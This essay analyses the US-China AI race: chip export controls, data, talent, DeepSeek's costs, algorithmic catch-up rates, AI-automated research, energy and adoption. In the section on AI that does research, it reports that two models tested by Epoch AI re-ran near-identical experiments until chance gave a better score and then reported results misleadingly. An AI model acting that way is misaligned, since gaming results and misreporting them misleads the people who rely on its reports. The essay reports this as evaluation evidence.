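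The policy turned out to be almost the reverse. The United States controlled chips through the foreign direct product rule, which lets it require licenses for goods made abroad with American technology. For equipment, it negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan instead of imposing a similar blanket ban. Restrictions often applied to particular companies or factories, and Schneider describes cases in which one Chinese factory was on the list but the one across the street wasn't. He also mentions a chart in which equipment exports doubled after the controls began. Chinese chipmakers therefore got a protected market and could still buy many of the machines they needed. Buchanan says in ChinaTalk that he would have liked to move sooner on equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. The United States did not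 restrict sales of that memory to China until December 2024. Some senators now want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

China's output of AI chips has grown, though the figures are uncertain. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies roughly 300,000 in 2025, more than Kessler's maximum. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, has to work without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It can print fine circuits with older equipment by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

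The United States still had a large lead in the last careful comparison. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025, Pilz and colleagues estimated that it held about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, while China held 15 percent. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's total, and Chinese systems are harder to find. The ratio also doesn't show how much the controls achieved, because American companies spent far more than Chinese ones.

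Some argue that the controls backfire because the United States is giving up a market it could have kept. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Every Chinese developer who buys from Nvidia also writes software for Nvidia's chips, which makes switching harder. The revenue from these sales also pays for American research. Beijing let in some H200s in August, but James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that it was already too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had taken over the market.

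Beijing's behavior supports half of this argument. It is keeping out chips that its companies want, even though they are short of computing power, because it wants China to depend less on American technology. It evidently agrees that Chinese chipmakers benefit when foreign competition disappears. But its behavior also undermines the hope that selling more chips would keep China dependent, since Beijing turned away most of the H200s the United States offered. Defenders of Huang's view can reply that Beijing became this determined only after the shock of 2022. That is probably partly true, but Beijing had set up the big fund to support Chinese chipmakers eight years earlier.

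The controls seem to have slowed China's access to compute while boosting its chip industry, and the weak restrictions on equipment made that boost larger than it needed to be. Buchanan is more positive. He says in an interview that his hypotheses about AI and the centrality of compute have been "validated", and that the core intuition behind the policy has held up well. He is judging his own work, and he discloses in the same interview that he advises Anthropic, which has publicly supported strict chip controls, as well as other AI and cyber companies. He held the same view of compute in 2020, however, so it can't have come from the advisory work. The success of larger models supports his claim that compute matters, but it is much weaker evidence on whether export controls were the right response.

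Buchanan told Schneider that the best defense of the policy is that it "buys us time". He doesn't claim that a lead in compute is enough, and said a country gets "zero points" if it builds a lead and then fails to use the time.

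## The case for talent, data, better algorithms and adoption

### China as an oil state of data

In 2020 data was the most popular rival to computing power. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, had compared China to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and a co-author preferred Saudi Arabia for the same comparison, in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*

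Allison and his co-author pointed to China's advantages in data. WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, against 22 million for Apple Pay in the United States, and every payment added to a record from which an AI system could judge a person's credit or tastes. The Communist Party had given four face-recognition companies access to a database of over 1.4 billion photos, and China had plenty of inexpensive workers to clean the data. They concluded that China would have the advantage if progress over the next decade came mostly from applying known methods. The United States would have it if breakthroughs mattered more, since American companies employed half of the world's AI "superstars" and could recruit from around the world.

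The years since look more like the second case. Language models learned mainly from text that developers in any country could gather from the web, not from faces or payments. Buchanan and Tantum Collins, a former White House colleague, could still write in *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) that no Chinese company matched the best American ones. The data argument is stronger for face recognition, where Chinese teams took the top five places in an international competition in 2018.

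Chips can also make up for some missing data. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, points out in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that developers already use trained models to write training examples for new ones and to give them feedback. A company with few chips can generate less of this data. It can also serve fewer users, so it gets less data on how people use its product.

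### What researchers say they lack

Allison's essay also states the talent view in one line: "In AI, brain power matters more than computing power." CSET, Buchanan's former employer, tested a similar claim in June and July 2022 by surveying more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies. Micah Musser and four colleagues published the results as *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023). They found potential respondents by searching databases with scripts they later released in CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*.

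More respondents chose talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra money, and as a limit on which projects they took on. Lack of data was also a more common reason for rejecting a project than lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) drew on over 500 participants in the same survey and also found more concern about talent and data than about compute.

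Compute ranked higher on other questions. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary, more than three quarters of researchers named insufficient computing power as a reason for revising projects. Fifty-nine percent said compute had driven AI progress over the previous ten years, but only 40 percent expected it to be the main driver in the next ten, with more of them choosing algorithms. CSET warned that researchers' sense of their own importance might bias such predictions. The warning also applies to their answers about talent, since researchers have an interest in the view that talent matters most.

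These answers are compatible, because a field can owe most of its progress to a few enormous computations while its typical project is short of people. In that case, though, the survey is weak evidence about those computations. A broad sample of the field includes few people from the handful of companies that train the largest models, and the respondents who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough. The survey also took place a few months before ChatGPT came out.

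Musser drew the opposite lesson in The Hill, arguing that policy should suit the whole field and not "a few important but anomalous language models". That is reasonable for a government that wants more good research in general, but it doesn't help much with the question Buchanan cared about, who would have the most capable systems. In 2023 CSET also said that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing, but demand for compute as a whole did not slow. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

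The survey is a bigger problem for another of Buchanan's proposals, to give universities access to compute. CSET found that most academics did not see compute as a major reason to leave for industry, and warned that handing out large amounts of compute could widen existing inequalities in who uses it.

As for the two countries, Allison and his co-author reported that China graduated 185,000 computer scientists a year and the United States 65,000. The American advantage lies in attracting people whom other countries have educated. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown study of research from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. The same share of students in American AI graduate programs came from abroad, and the vast majority have historically stayed. (Allison's essay has four in five Chinese students abroad going home,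 but that figure covers all subjects.)

This advantage is easier to lose than a lead in chip-making equipment. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, and Buchanan and Collins cite an early forecast that international enrollment would fall by 30 to 40 percent that year. When a researcher leaves California for Beijing, the United States loses talent and China gains it. Buchanan seems to give talent more weight than he used to. In 2020 he put compute first, but in 2025 he and Collins wrote that progress depends "as much on talented people" as on technology and computing power.

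### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that matched or beat American competitors on several tests and had apparently cost far less to train. Nvidia's share price fell from $144 to $118 within days. Davis (2025), in *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, argued that R1 refuted the theory behind the export controls. In his account, Buchanan and his colleagues had bet on compute, Chinese engineers responded by making their algorithms more efficient, and the controls sped up the progress they were meant to slow.

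Davis also writes that Buchanan's Foreign Affairs article presents the AI triad as a complement to the nuclear triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. The article doesn't make this comparison. The mistake doesn't affect Davis's main criticism, because the article does put compute first.

The famous cost figure of about $5.6 million comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which the company developed R1. It is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers the final training of V3 but leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. It is therefore not directly comparable to an American company's whole budget.

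V3 was still impressively efficient. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule that gave GPT-3's total, that comes to

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

DeepSeek designed V3 to use only some of its parameters for each token. Using all of them would have taken 18 times as much compute. Even with this saving, V3 needed about ten times as much compute as GPT-3.

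Heim had answered much of Davis's criticism before Davis made it. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls and might also have H800s, which the first version of the rules allowed. He expected the controls to matter more as training runs grew and when companies had to serve millions of users. Serving models like R1 takes more chip time because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

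The weakness of this reply is that if every good Chinese model is taken to show only that the controls haven't had time to work, no such model could count as evidence against them. In the same conversation, the historian Chris Miller mentioned that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States. That is harder to explain away, because a shortage of chips should raise prices, though weak demand could be keeping them low.

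Davis's deeper mistake is to treat algorithms and compute as alternatives. A better algorithm gets more out of every chip, so a company with ten times the chips also gains from the same improvement. His account also holds only if the controls hurt DeepSeek, since otherwise they would have given it no reason to economize. DeepSeek did show that a lead in chips is a smaller advantage than the chip count suggests, though how much smaller depends on how fast algorithms improve.

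### How quickly a follower can catch up

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much additional compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, within which the training recipe stayed the same and the compute changed. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants the same capability a year later can therefore divide the compute by

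e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate is shaky because it rests on three families. Two show gains of four- and fivefold a year and the third shows twentyfold, with a full range from no gain to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates gains of 16- to 60-fold a year by tracking the model that reached each level with the least compute. A commenter on the post objects that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, drive this result, because their developers used enormous compute to make up for poor methods and the next model to reach the same level therefore looks like a huge advance.

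Now suppose, with an invented ratio, that a follower has one-seventh of the leader's training compute and the same methods. At sixfold a year, it reaches the leader's present level when

6^t = 7, which gives t = ln 7 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.09 years, or about 13 months.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Earlier estimate for 2012–2023, cited by MIRI | 21 months |
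| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 13 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 8 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 6 months |

The example assumes that the follower's compute stays fixed, that it has enough data, and that it gets every improvement as soon as the leader does. The last assumption is generous to the follower, since the leading American companies no longer publish many of their methods. The example also assumes that improvements help small training runs as much as large ones, which Ho and colleagues did not have the data to test. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a reason to doubt this. It reports that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has an advantage over an earlier design that grows with scale. A follower with few chips would get less out of an improvement like that.

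The leader benefits from the same improvements, so after 13 months it is still ahead by a factor of seven. If its training compute also grows fourfold a year and the follower's doesn't grow, the gap widens to about 32, and the follower is 23 months behind instead of 13. If both increase their compute fourfold a year, the gap stays at seven but the delay shrinks to about seven months. Faster progress shortens the delay that a given lead in chips provides, which is a problem for Buchanan's defense of the export controls as a way to gain time.

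Jared Kaplan's scaling-law paper helped convince Buchanan that compute was central. In December 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He added that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

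Both statements can be true because researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, and those experiments require chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds this into its forecasts, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Some of the credit Kaplan gives to algorithms therefore belongs to the compute used to discover them.

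Kaplan's figures are a bigger problem for regulators who use compute to decide which models to oversee, because a count of operations is now a weaker guide to what a model can do. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, but the lower threshold would bring more of its own models under regulation.

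### AI that does research

If AI systems could do the work of researchers, a country could get more talent by running more chips. Heim makes this argument for compute, saying that a company with ten times as much compute has, in effect, ten times as many AI employees.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 chip-hours each and asked them to invent a training method. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then reported the results misleadingly,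 so people had to check everything. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still didn't match it.

This is one task, and progress is fast. There is also evidence that AI already speeds up research when people direct it. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

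METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips for their experiments. He uses a simple model:

research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Ten times the labor makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast if the number of chips stays the same, but ten times as fast if chips also increase tenfold. The exponents are assumptions, but the general point doesn't depend on them. When AI makes research labor plentiful, the chips for testing ideas become the bottleneck. Automation would therefore make compute more important, both for running the AI researchers and for testing their ideas. For now, Epoch's results suggest that someone still has to tell good ideas from bad ones.

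### Energy and espionage

Chips need electricity, which the triad doesn't include. Buchanan and Collins cite Anthropic's estimate that the United States needs 50 gigawatts of new supply for AI by 2028. Buchanan advises Anthropic, which would benefit from cheaper power. Fifty gigawatts would run about 36 million H100-generation chips and is roughly what Argentina uses. The United States added almost no net capacity between 2005 and 2020, though it added more than 100 gigawatts after Biden took office.

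Buchanan divided up the inputs because each needs different policy tools, and by that standard energy deserves its own place, even though it could be counted as part of compute because chips need power. The main obstacles are permits, environmental reviews and long waits to connect to the grid, which export controls don't address. The two countries' positions are also reversed, since China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Buchanan and Collins add that China has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in a single month, nearly double the American need. This comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because solar panels and wind turbines produce much less on average than their rated capacity, while data centers run day and night.

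If American companies can't get power at home, they may build in the Gulf states instead. Buchanan and Collins worry that a host government could then punish Washington "with the flick of a switch".

Espionage also threatens the lead. Someone who steals a trained model avoids the cost of training it but still needs chips to run it. Algorithmic secrets can leak without hacking, and Heim says that someone could pick them up at the right parties in San Francisco. Buchanan and Collins want the government to share intelligence about hacking and help companies vet foreign staff. But Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk objects that security clearances would shut out many of the foreigners American laboratories depend on, and that dividing researchers into sealed groups would stop them from learning from one another.

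### Adoption

The triad describes how a system learns, but not how an army or a company then uses it. Buchanan now thinks the United States could lose at the adoption stage. He gives the example of the tank in both *The AI Grand Bargain* and the later interview with ChinaTalk. Britain and France invented it during the First World War, but Germany worked out how to use it and overran France in 1940.

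In the interview, Buchanan divides the competition with China into building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them for national security. Compute mainly helps with the first. For the third, he wants someone like Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the US Navy's nuclear fleet, to get new models into classified work quickly and redesign the work around them, as factories had to be redesigned for electricity. In their article, Buchanan and Collins assert that China has gained an edge by fusing its AI industry with its security services. Buchanan is less sure in the interview, and says he would love to know how far this is true in practice.

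The tank example fits 1940, when the Allies had plenty of tanks and used them badly. It fits the rest of the war less well, because Germany lost to countries that built far more tanks and had learned to use them. In a long contest, the quantity of equipment mattered a great deal too.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the broader case for adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout their economies, more than by inventing it or dominating one new industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead because it spread machine-based manufacturing widely and trained many ordinary engineers to work with it.

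Allison and his co-author expected an age of implementation to favor China. Jeffrey Ding's work suggests the reverse, because he finds China much worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. They are partly looking at different kinds of adoption. Chinese consumers took up mobile payments quickly while Americans kept using credit cards, but Chinese businesses were slower to adopt cloud computing and industrial software. If Ding is right, a government should worry less about a few brilliant researchers and more about how many nurses, accountants and factory engineers can use AI well. Of the talent policies in Buchanan's 2020 report, worker retraining and certificates for AI skills fit that goal better than visas for top scientists.
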